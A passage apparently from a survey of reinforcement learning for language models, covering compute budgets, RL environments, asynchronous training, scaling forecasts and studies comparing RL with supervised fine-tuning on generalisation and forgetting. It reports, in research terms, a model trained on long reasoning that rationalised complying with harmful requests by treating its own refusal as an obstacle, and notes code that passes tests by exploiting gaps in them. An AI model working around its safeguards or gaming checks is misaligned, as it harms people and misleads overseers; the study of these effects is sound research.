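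GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic. In pre-training, the text already exists, so a GPU can process all the tokens of a long passage at once. During RL, the model writes its rollouts one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token, which leaves its processors idle much of the time. Generating many rollouts side by side reduces the idle time, but RL still does less arithmetic per GPU-hour than pre-training.

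Epoch AI, a research institute, assumes in its cost estimates that GPUs reach 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in pre-training, but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, a GPU does half as much arithmetic per hour in RL as in pre-training. Beam's RL would then have taken at least 0.85 times as much arithmetic as its pre-training, and Inkling 2 Small's about twice as much. Across the full ranges, Inkling 2 Small's figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 5. GPU-hours are still the better guide to cost, since a company also pays for GPUs while they are idle.

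The largest American companies do not publish such figures for individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute, and Lambert reproduces the chart from a news site. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are projections. Because the total grows enormously over this period, a falling share doesn't mean that the companies spend less on pre-training.

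Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This fits the SemiAnalysis estimate but can't confirm the split between pre-training and RL, because research and development includes both.

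A large RL run does not guarantee a strong model. Beam scored 18 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 11th of the 12 open models listed, according to FutureSearch. Inkling 2 Small scored 31, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), although its RL stage took about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. The two scores may come from different versions of the index, and Reflection was also trying to make Beam's answers short. Still, the gap suggests that the training tasks, the base model and the efficiency of the software matter at least as much as the number of GPU-hours.

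### Building environments

Much of the work since 2025 has gone into creating tasks. In current usage, an RL environment is a package that contains a task, a starting state, the tools the model may use and a way to score the result. A coding environment might hold a copy of a software project with a known bug, a command line, and tests that fail until the model fixes the bug. Each rollout, or attempt at the task, needs its own isolated copy of the environment, called a sandbox, so that attempts cannot affect each other.

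Lambert puts the number of environments in a large current RL run at about a million. Developers can write the tasks by hand, have models generate them, or derive them from what users do. SemiAnalysis says that user data let Cursor and Windsurf, two makers of coding tools, train competitive models without the resources of a large laboratory. Companies also buy environments. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expected the laboratories' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026 and put the price of a single high-quality software task at more than $10,000, as 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. A task can be worth that much because, unlike a demonstration, it can be reused, with the model producing new attempts that each receive a new score.

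Tests alone are often not a good enough score, because a program can pass them and still be badly written, or pass only by exploiting a gap in them. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and for many of them a second AI agent graded both the model's approach and whether the code passed. The company also varied the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and the method of shortening the record of earlier steps when it grows too long. This should help keep the model from learning habits that work in only one setup.

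Developers can also make the reward depend on how many tokens an answer uses. Reflection penalised Beam for every unnecessary token, but its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that with a naive penalty, a model learns not to solve the task at all. Suppose success earns 1 point, every 10,000 tokens subtract 0.1, and a real attempt takes 50,000 tokens. A model that succeeds 30% of the time averages $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ points when it tries, so it does better by giving up at once for roughly 0 points. If it succeeds 80% of the time, trying earns 0.3 points on average. Antonoglou's solution was a very large amount of RL, with which a model can learn both to solve the task and to be brief.

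Agent tasks also need many CPUs as well as GPUs, for work such as compiling code or running a browser. Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for experiments and evaluations. Its use peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs, or about 84 for every GPU in the RL run.

### Keeping the hardware busy

Lambert describes RL at the largest scale as mostly a problem of engineering, stability and throughput. In the simplest design, synchronous training, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for all of them to finish, updates the model and starts again. This wastes a lot of time because rollouts vary greatly in length. If a system runs 64 rollouts in parallel, and 63 take ten minutes while one takes an hour, the rollouts use 690 of 3,840 slot-minutes and the other 82% is idle.

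Asynchronous training avoids the wait. Some GPUs generate rollouts continuously, starting a new one whenever one ends. Others update the model and regularly send the new parameters to the first group. Some systems replace the parameters mid-rollout, so successive versions of the model write different parts of the same answer.

The two groups of GPUs then have to keep pace with each other. If generation is too slow, the training GPUs sit idle. If it is too fast, finished rollouts queue up, and the model that wrote them is several updates old by the time the trainer uses them. Chen and colleagues treat this balance as the central design problem of current RL systems. Stale rollouts also make training partly off-policy, which compromises one of RL's defining features. The system therefore needs importance sampling and clipping, introduced earlier as ways to reuse a batch, even when it uses each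 rollout only once.

Asynchronous training also made it possible to run RL on computers that are far apart. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on a changing collection of machines that anyone could add to. Because a contributor might send false rollouts, the team built TOPLOC, a tool that checks that each rollout came from the right model. RL is easier to distribute this way than pre-training because each contributor can work alone for minutes and send back only text and a few numbers. In pre-training, the machines have to exchange much more data.

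Another difficulty is that the sampling and training software compute different probabilities, as described earlier. This mismatch is worse for mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1, Beam and Inkling 2 Small. In these models, a small component called a router chooses which parts of the network process each token. A tiny numerical difference can change the router's choice, and then different parameters compute the token's probability.

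Lambert's lecture covers two common remedies. Truncated importance sampling caps each token's weight in the update. If the cap is 2, a token whose probability ratio is 5 gets a weight of 2. This introduces a small bias but prevents a few tokens from dominating the update. Routing replay records which parts of the network the sampler used and makes the training software use the same ones.

### Predicting the results of longer runs

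In pre-training, developers had long been able to forecast a large run from small ones. RL had no such method at first, so a company could not tell whether a recipe that looked good after a day would still look good after a month. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate $R$ on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve in the compute $C$:

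$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the success rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is.

A recipe that improves quickly, with a low $C_{\text{mid}}$, does not always have a high ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start at 20% with $B = 1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to that ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 10,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first leads by 41% to 33% after 5,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 56% to 49% after 100,000, so a developer who stopped the comparison early would choose the one with the lower ceiling.

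Khatri and colleagues found that many debated details, such as how to normalise advantages, mainly affected speed. A few choices changed the ceiling. For example, computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision reduced the mismatch between sampling and training software and raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. They combined the best choices into one recipe and tested it in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. The results closely followed their forecast, a curve fitted to the early part of the run.

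The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so its ceiling is not a limit on RL in general. A larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study had a much higher ceiling than the main 8-billion-parameter model, and passed that model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute. But the S-shape does mean we shouldn't expect the steady rise on OpenAI's o1 charts to continue indefinitely, because past a certain point the same model gains very little from more training on the same problems.

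### Open tools

Outside the large companies, software was often the obstacle. A working RL system needs a fast text generator, a trainer, a way to move parameters between the two, and sandboxes. Free packages now supply these parts. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2, maintains a library of environments and verifiers and an asynchronous trainer called prime-rl. *Modern Post-Training* (Brown, 2026) presents these tools together with a public hub for sharing environments. The same environment can be used to test a model, train it with RL or produce successful rollouts for SFT.

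Thinking Machines Lab sells a training service called Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune large models without owning GPUs. The company released its first Inkling model in July 2026. According to Raschka, the model's post-training began with SFT on text generated by other developers' open models. Most of the post-training compute then went into RL, with more than 30 million rollouts.

### Three doubters

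While spending on RL rose during 2025, several well-known figures questioned it, for quite different reasons.

In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called RL terrible because models learn so little from each attempt, and compared it to "sucking supervision through a straw". This is again the credit assignment problem, because a single score rewards every step of a successful solution, including the wrong turns. A later section covers attempts to measure how much information one score carries. Karpathy did not recommend a return to imitation, and said earlier methods were much worse. Two months before the interview, he had been optimistic about environments and doubtful only about RL as the way to learn from them.

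The objection, which concerns efficiency, has become more relevant as agents' rollouts have grown longer. But an inefficient method can still be worth using if nothing else gives the same result, and developers who could afford 100 million rollouts used them despite the waste.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding work on RL, argued in September 2025 that a model trained to predict what people would write has no goal in the world and no way to find out whether it was right. An animal, by contrast, acts, sees what happens and keeps learning all its life. He therefore expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, and considered pre-training on human text a poor foundation for such systems.

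RLVR addresses part of this criticism, since a verifier gives the model a goal and feedback on whether it succeeded. It does not address the point about lifelong learning, because a model usually stops learning once its developer releases it. RLVR's successes also do not refute Sutton's view of pre-training, because nobody has trained a comparable system without human text, which a direct comparison would require.

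The philosopher Toby Ord estimated from published charts that using ten times as much compute for RL improves results about as much as letting the model use three times as much compute when it answers. At that rate, matching the improvement from 100 times as much compute at answering time would take 10,000 times as much RL. Other researchers have estimated that 1,000 times as much compute at answering time is worth about 100 times as much pre-training, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Together, these estimates imply that achieving the same step through RL would take a million times as much of it. Ord also argued that reasoning models had gained mostly from writing longer answers, not from RL making each token more useful.

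These are rough estimates from a few charts, and they assume that the methods stay the same. But Ord's concern about cost does not depend on the exact numbers. When RL took 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raised total GPU-hours by only about 43%. When RL takes four times as many GPU-hours as pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total more than eight times as large. The first large increases in RL therefore added relatively little to total compute, but this is no longer true for models like Beam and Inkling 2 Small. Further progress has to come from larger budgets, better methods and tasks, or better base models.

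### Faster progress in pre-training

Pre-training had not stalled by 2025, according to figures OpenAI published in November 2026, though many commentators that year thought it had and that RL had taken over as the source of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well the company's base models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of their training data. The measure is log-perplexity, the pre-training loss averaged over all tokens, so lower is better.

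In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of 17% a year afterwards. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory. The figures cover one company and one kind of text, and the faster trend is based on less than a year of models.

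Pachocki sees RL and similar methods mostly as ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Anthropic's data show how much difference the harnessing can make. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on the RL stage. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3.

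The improvements between models with equal loss must have come from something after pre-training, though not necessarily from RL alone. SFT data changed too, and 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering, which supports Ord's point about longer answers. Conversely, Radar Digital notes that improvement on measures of capability sped up much less in 2026 than improvement in OpenAI's loss, and that researchers disagree on why.

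The two kinds of progress also reinforce each other. If a better base model raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1% to 10%, GRPO gets a usable signal from about seven times as many groups of eight rollouts. This makes it hard to tell how much each stage contributed to a finished model, and complicates Pachocki's suggestion that companies use loss to agree on limits for AI development. Kaplan warns that limiting only pre-training loss could lead developers to put even more into RL, which brings safety risks of its own.

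## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

Developers run most of their RL on mathematics and software, where a program can check the answers, but people use the models for many other tasks. How useful the training is therefore depends partly on how well it generalises, meaning how much it improves performance on tasks unlike those in training. An influential study from early 2025 concluded that RL generalises while SFT memorises. Later experiments suggest that SFT can generalise about as well if the demonstrations are suitable and training lasts long enough.

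### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a Llama model with 11 billion parameters on two tasks and then changed a rule for the test. In one task, a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 6, a 4 and a 2, 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the test rule the same combination makes 27, so the model needs a different solution, such as 13 × 2 + 4 − 6. The prompt always stated which rule applied.

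The other task is to follow directions through city streets. In training the model chose among compass directions such as "northeast", and in the test among relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. Every run started from a checkpoint that had already been through some SFT, and continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute. The table gives results under the new rule, as the share of card games solved or of navigation steps taken correctly:

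| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL does better than SFT in every row, but SFT's loss is always larger than RL's gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of SFT does damage than that RL teaches general skills. RL's gain in the card game also depended on letting the model try again after a verifier commented on each answer. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, but with one round by only 0.5.

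RL also needed the right amount of SFT beforehand. Without any SFT, the model's answers were too long and disorganised to yield a usable reward. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rule.

SFT probably collapsed because the demonstrations all followed one rule, so a model could reproduce them perfectly while ignoring the sentence that stated the rule. RL also trained on one rule, but it stops changing the model on problems the model already solves, whereas SFT keeps pushing the model towards the demonstrator's exact text. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes most of the apparent memorisation to unvarying prompts. When the training prompts varied and the demonstrations included step-by-step reasoning, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's decision-making tasks. Varied prompts helped the model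 cope with redefined instructions, and the reasoning helped it with harder problems.

### From mathematics to other subjects

A new rule in a card game is a narrow test of generalisation. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. The researchers first compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that gains from RL usually carried over to other subjects more than gains from SFT did. However, in their main comparison all five RL models started from base models, while seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, which had more existing abilities that further training could weaken.

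Their controlled experiment is more informative. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions with long reasoning, and they kept the correct ones. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of each kind:

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
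|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| RL | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT did generalise to other reasoning tasks, gaining 15 points against RL's 21. Most of the difference came from programming, where RL scored 40.6% and SFT 21.9%. The two were close on graduate-level science questions, at 57.7% and 55.9%, and SFT was ahead on planning problems. They contrast sharply in the last column, where SFT made the model much worse. This decline is mainly a loss of earlier abilities, which the next section covers.

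Both methods went through the problems about one and a half times, but RL trained on about 16 times as many answers because it produced 16 rollouts for each problem, while SFT had one solution.

### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that SFT had not run for long enough. They collected 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions, also written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through this data, Qwen3-14B-Base showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They then trained for eight passes.

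Performance in other subjects first fell and then rose above its starting level. The smaller Qwen3-8B-Base shows this clearly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each:

| Passes through the data | Accuracy | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 1,200 |
| 0.25 | 27.1% | 12,600 |
| 1 | 27.3% | 25,000 |
| 2 | 37.9% | 18,300 |
| 4 | 48.8% | 15,100 |
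| 8 | 48.5% | 14,000 |

After one pass the model was hardly better than guessing. It had learned to write long answers but not yet to use the length well. Its answers averaged 25,000 tokens and the test cut them off at 32,768, so many probably never reached a conclusion. Later in training the answers became shorter and more accurate.

Repeating examples helped even when the number of updates and the batch size were held fixed. Eight passes through 2,500 examples brought the 14-billion-parameter model to 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples. Training can also go on too long. With 16 passes and a high, constant learning rate, performance fell again, even in mathematics.

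### What the demonstrations contain

Longer training helps only if the demonstrations are good. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on several kinds of data with the same schedule, and also ran GRPO on the same problems as the main SFT run:

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| SFT on long reasoning about mathematics | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
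| SFT on the same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| SFT on short human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| SFT on long reasoning about a number game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| GRPO | 86.6% | 44.0% | 51.2% |

(An appendix gives the starting score on GPQA-Diamond as 41.8%.)

The short human solutions made the model worse in all three subjects, so researchers who used only such data would conclude that SFT does not generalise. The number game, Countdown, is particularly relevant because the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in Chu and colleagues' card game. The demonstrations contained almost no mathematical or scientific knowledge, but they showed how to try an approach, check it and go back. SFT on them improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science, though it slightly reduced the model's ability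 to follow instructions.

Smaller models gained less from training on long mathematical reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 14.3% to 9.4%, and it kept writing very long answers. Ren and colleagues think weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the procedure.

The training also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a test of such requests, the 14-billion-parameter model's compliance rate rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, but only to 23.3% when it was trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The model often justified helping in its reasoning, for example by deciding that a request was educational. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat its own refusal as an obstacle to work around. Their comparison with GRPO didn't include this test, so it doesn't show whether RL would have had the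 same effect.

SFT's lead over GRPO in the table is weak evidence that SFT generalises better. The table's GRPO model scored 19.7% on the 2024 AIME, while Huan and colleagues reached 55.7% with GRPO on the same base model, so SFT beat a weak RL run. The SFT model also learned from a stronger model, whereas GRPO's only feedback was whether its answers were correct and in the right format. Even so, the SFT model scored 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, above the 57.7% of Huan and colleagues' GRPO model, and the two started from similar scores. Longer SFT, with the same base model and teacher, was enough to turn weak transfer into strong transfer.

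### Which examples each method learns from

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that much of RL's advantage comes from unintentional data filtering, since GRPO gets no training signal from problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. SFT doesn't filter its data this way, and the hardest examples influence it most because they produce the largest gradients.

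They tested this on Qwen models that process images. The model answered each training example eight times. They called the example easy if all the answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise, and then ran SFT on equal amounts of each. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training on hard photographs raised accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of object by 7.1 points, but lowered accuracy on drawings and other artistic versions by 14.1 points. Training on medium examples raised accuracy on photographs by about as much, and raised accuracy on the artistic versions by 1.4 points.

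In the full comparison, they averaged four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions:

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on everything | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on everything | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 61.1% |

(The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores average 61.1%.)

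Only 13.5% of the photographs were hard, but removing them moved SFT from behind RL to ahead of it. Sorting the data and running SFT also took only a fifth to a third as long as GRPO. The result is convincing for these tasks, in which the model mostly names or locates an object. It's less clear that it applies to long reasoning, where a difficult problem may come with a solution the model can learn from.

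RL also differs from ordinary SFT in how many answers the model trains on and where they come from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, varied both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other areas, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. For SFT, they used correct solutions from either a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or the RL-trained model. With one solution per problem, SFT from either source matched RL in mathematics but not in the other areas. The RL-trained model's solutions worked better than the larger model's, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model worked best.

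They then gave SFT as many answers as RL had used. Matching the number of correct answers, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match RL's total of about 138,000, closed it completely. This is surprising because SFT was copying the wrong answers as if they were right, and Setlur and colleagues found that bad steps in correct solutions do harm. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers still contain many useful steps.

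On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, RL averaged 42.5 and the best SFT mixture 42.6, while SFT on the larger model's answers alone averaged 39.7. The 0.1 difference is a tie, and the comparison slightly favours SFT because the best of several mixtures was chosen after seeing the results.

Larger datasets may help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. A language model labelled the methods in the solutions and found 138, with a few accounting for most of the data. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. Hou and colleagues also prove, for a very simple one-layer network, that SFT fails on test problems that need a method too rare in its data, while RL learns every correct method equally, as in the three-answer example. But the proof assumes that RL uses the exact expected reward, and a real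 run with eight rollouts per problem can miss rare methods too.

### Rewriting the demonstrations

If solutions close to the model's own style teach it best, developers could rewrite expert solutions in that style. Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, do this before running ordinary SFT:

1. The base model reads the problem and the expert's solution, and starts an answer in its own words.
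2. The program cuts this draft at a random point, and the model writes a new continuation, still with the expert's solution in view.
3. The program works out how probable the old and new drafts would be if the model had not seen the expert's solution. It tends to keep the more probable one, after correcting for how easily step 2 produces each.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, extends the draft and continues until the answer is complete.

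In principle, this method approaches the same distribution as rejection sampling, but it starts from a correct answer instead of requiring the model to find one unaided.

Karan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on unseen ones and on two other mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | MATH, harder problems | AMC | GSM8K |
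|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 13.3% | 57.9% |
| SFT on the original solutions | 24.3% | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| SFT on the rewritten solutions | 49.5% | 27.7% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 24.9% | 80.8% |

Both SFT runs used the same problems and the same loss, so the large difference in their results must come mainly from the text of the solutions. Solutions rewritten to suit a different model, Olmo, worked very badly for Qwen, which supports the idea that demonstrations have to fit the model being trained.

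The comparison with GRPO is less reliable because Karan and colleagues tuned the settings for SFT but used default ones for GRPO. Their most striking result, 58.2% against 31.3% on MATH500, is also a doubtful test of generalisation. They trained on 8,230 problems, but MATH's official training set has only 7,500, so some must have come from the official test set, from which MATH500 is drawn. In medicine, where they did not compare with GRPO, rewriting raised accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.8%.

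Rewriting also takes a lot of compute. By the paper's formula, each solution takes roughly 150,000 tokens or more, enough for at least 80 maximum-length rollouts.

### Which comparisons are matched

None of these studies holds everything equal except the training method:

| Study | The same for SFT and RL | Main differences | Better on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, compute | SFT had one fixed rule and no long reasoning to copy | RL |
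| Huan and colleagues | Problems, passes through them | RL had 16 answers per problem, SFT one | RL |
| Ren and colleagues | Problems, number of updates | SFT had a strong teacher, and the RL run was weak | SFT |
| Lu and colleagues | Pool of examples, number of updates | SFT skipped the hard examples | SFT, by 0.7 to 1.6 points |
| Hou and colleagues | Problems, number of answers | SFT copied a larger model and an RL-trained one | About equal |
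| Karan and colleagues | Problems | SFT had rewritten expert solutions and tuned settings | About equal |

The tests differ as well, and some partly measure whether the model answers in the expected form. In Hou and colleagues' first experiment, SFT on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 10%. Ignorance alone cannot explain a score that far below chance, so most of the answers were probably in the wrong format. RL scored 45.7%, and this one test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two methods' twelve-test averages. Huan and colleagues' SFT model likewise scored 2.3% on a test that involves distinguishing facts from invented statements. Such failures matter to users, but they are weak evidence of whether the model can reason in a new subject.

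Hou and colleagues' comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the training method, since it gave both methods the same problems and the same number of answers. The two methods tied, which is good evidence that the SFT loss does not itself prevent generalisation. But the best SFT data came largely from a model that had already been through RL, so SFT reproduced the benefits of RL but still depended on an earlier RL run. The other successful SFT runs on reasoning tasks relied on a stronger model or on expert solutions. RL needed only a way to check answers and a model that sometimes got them right. This difference matters most to developers of the strongest models, because they have no better model to copy.

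## Does reinforcement learning preserve a model's earlier abilities better?

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it could already do, because all its abilities depend on the same parameters. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and have studied it in neural networks since the 1980s. In one experiment described in the previous section, SFT on mathematics made a model much worse at tasks that need little reasoning, while RL on the same problems made it better at those tasks. Several studies since 2025 report a similar contrast but explain it differently. A study from November 2026 questioned whether SFT has to cause much forgetting.

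### Comparing models that learned equally well

A model that barely changes forgets little, so a fair comparison must account for how much each model learned. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, varying settings such as the learning rate, which scales each parameter update, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each update. They plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on earlier abilities and fitted a curve to each method's best trade-offs, the models that no other model trained with that method matched or beat on both measures.

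In three of the new tasks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. Six benchmarks measured its earlier abilities, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. In the fourth task, a robot-control model learned to pick up a can in simulation, and forgetting was measured by whether it could still open and close drawers. The RL runs had no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point.

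With RL, earlier abilities hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT they declined, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in earlier abilities. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the earlier abilities at moderate accuracy but lost them quickly as accuracy neared its maximum. Larger models had the same trade-off, which appeared after SFT on chemistry in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

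### Many correct solutions at different distances

To find the reason, Shenfeld and colleagues designed a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, any of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is correct. They first trained the network both on this task and on recognising items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. They measured forgetting by the drop in its accuracy on clothing.

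The network can solve the task perfectly however it divides its probability among the five correct answers. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled each even digit 0 or 4 at random, and each odd digit 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity.

Some of these solutions are much closer to the starting network than others. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives the even digits a total probability of 60%, but only 5% to the answer 0. Training could raise all five even answers in proportion until they total 98%. The KL divergence from the starting network is then

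$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.98} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.02} \approx 0.90$$

If training instead gives 98% probability to the answer 0 alone and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 3.52. The network is right 98% of the time in the first case and about 99% in the second.

On-policy training tends towards a solution closer to the starting model because it reinforces answers the model itself samples, and these are rarely ones it considered unlikely. SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated answer, however unlikely it was. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one. They call this tendency "RL's Razor".

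Real training only approximates this. In the three-answer example, the nearest correct policy would keep A and C in their original ratio of 2 to 3, but an RL step shifted the ratio towards C because C started out more likely.

### Predicting forgetting from KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. The best one was the KL divergence between the model before training, $\pi_0$, and after training, $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

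$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

In the digit task, a quadratic curve in this divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.96, which means it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two SFT labellings led to different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve. Other measures of change predicted forgetting less well:

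| Measure of how far training moved the network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Size of the change in the parameters, measured three ways | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in the network's internal activity, measured two ways | 0.52 to 0.55 |

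For the language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71, a clearly looser relationship than in the digit task. Part of the difference is probably noise, since the divergence between two language models can only be estimated from samples. The relationship is still useful because developers can estimate the divergence without testing any earlier ability. However, Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change in the answers to new prompts should do more damage to earlier abilities.

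If forgetting depends on distance from the starting model, SFT should cause little forgetting when its labels are close to what the model would already produce. The digit task is simple enough that researchers can calculate, for each picture, the fully correct distribution nearest to the starting network's. SFT on labels drawn from these ideal distributions caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. Forgetting therefore depends heavily on the labels, and minimising the SFT loss does not in itself cause severe forgetting. Nobody can calculate the ideal distribution for long answers, but rejection sampling approximates it.

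### Negative examples or the model's own text

RL might forget less because it trains on the model's own answers, or because it makes wrong answers less likely.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, its accuracy on school science had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT, but only from a peak of 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general test outside the training tasks, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

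However, SFT improved the model more than GRPO did on questions about medical images, raising accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. The main experiments also used only one learning rate for each method, and the rate for SFT was ten times the rate for RL. One RL algorithm, ReMax, did not preserve the model's earlier abilities and cut its MMLU-Pro score to 35.4%.

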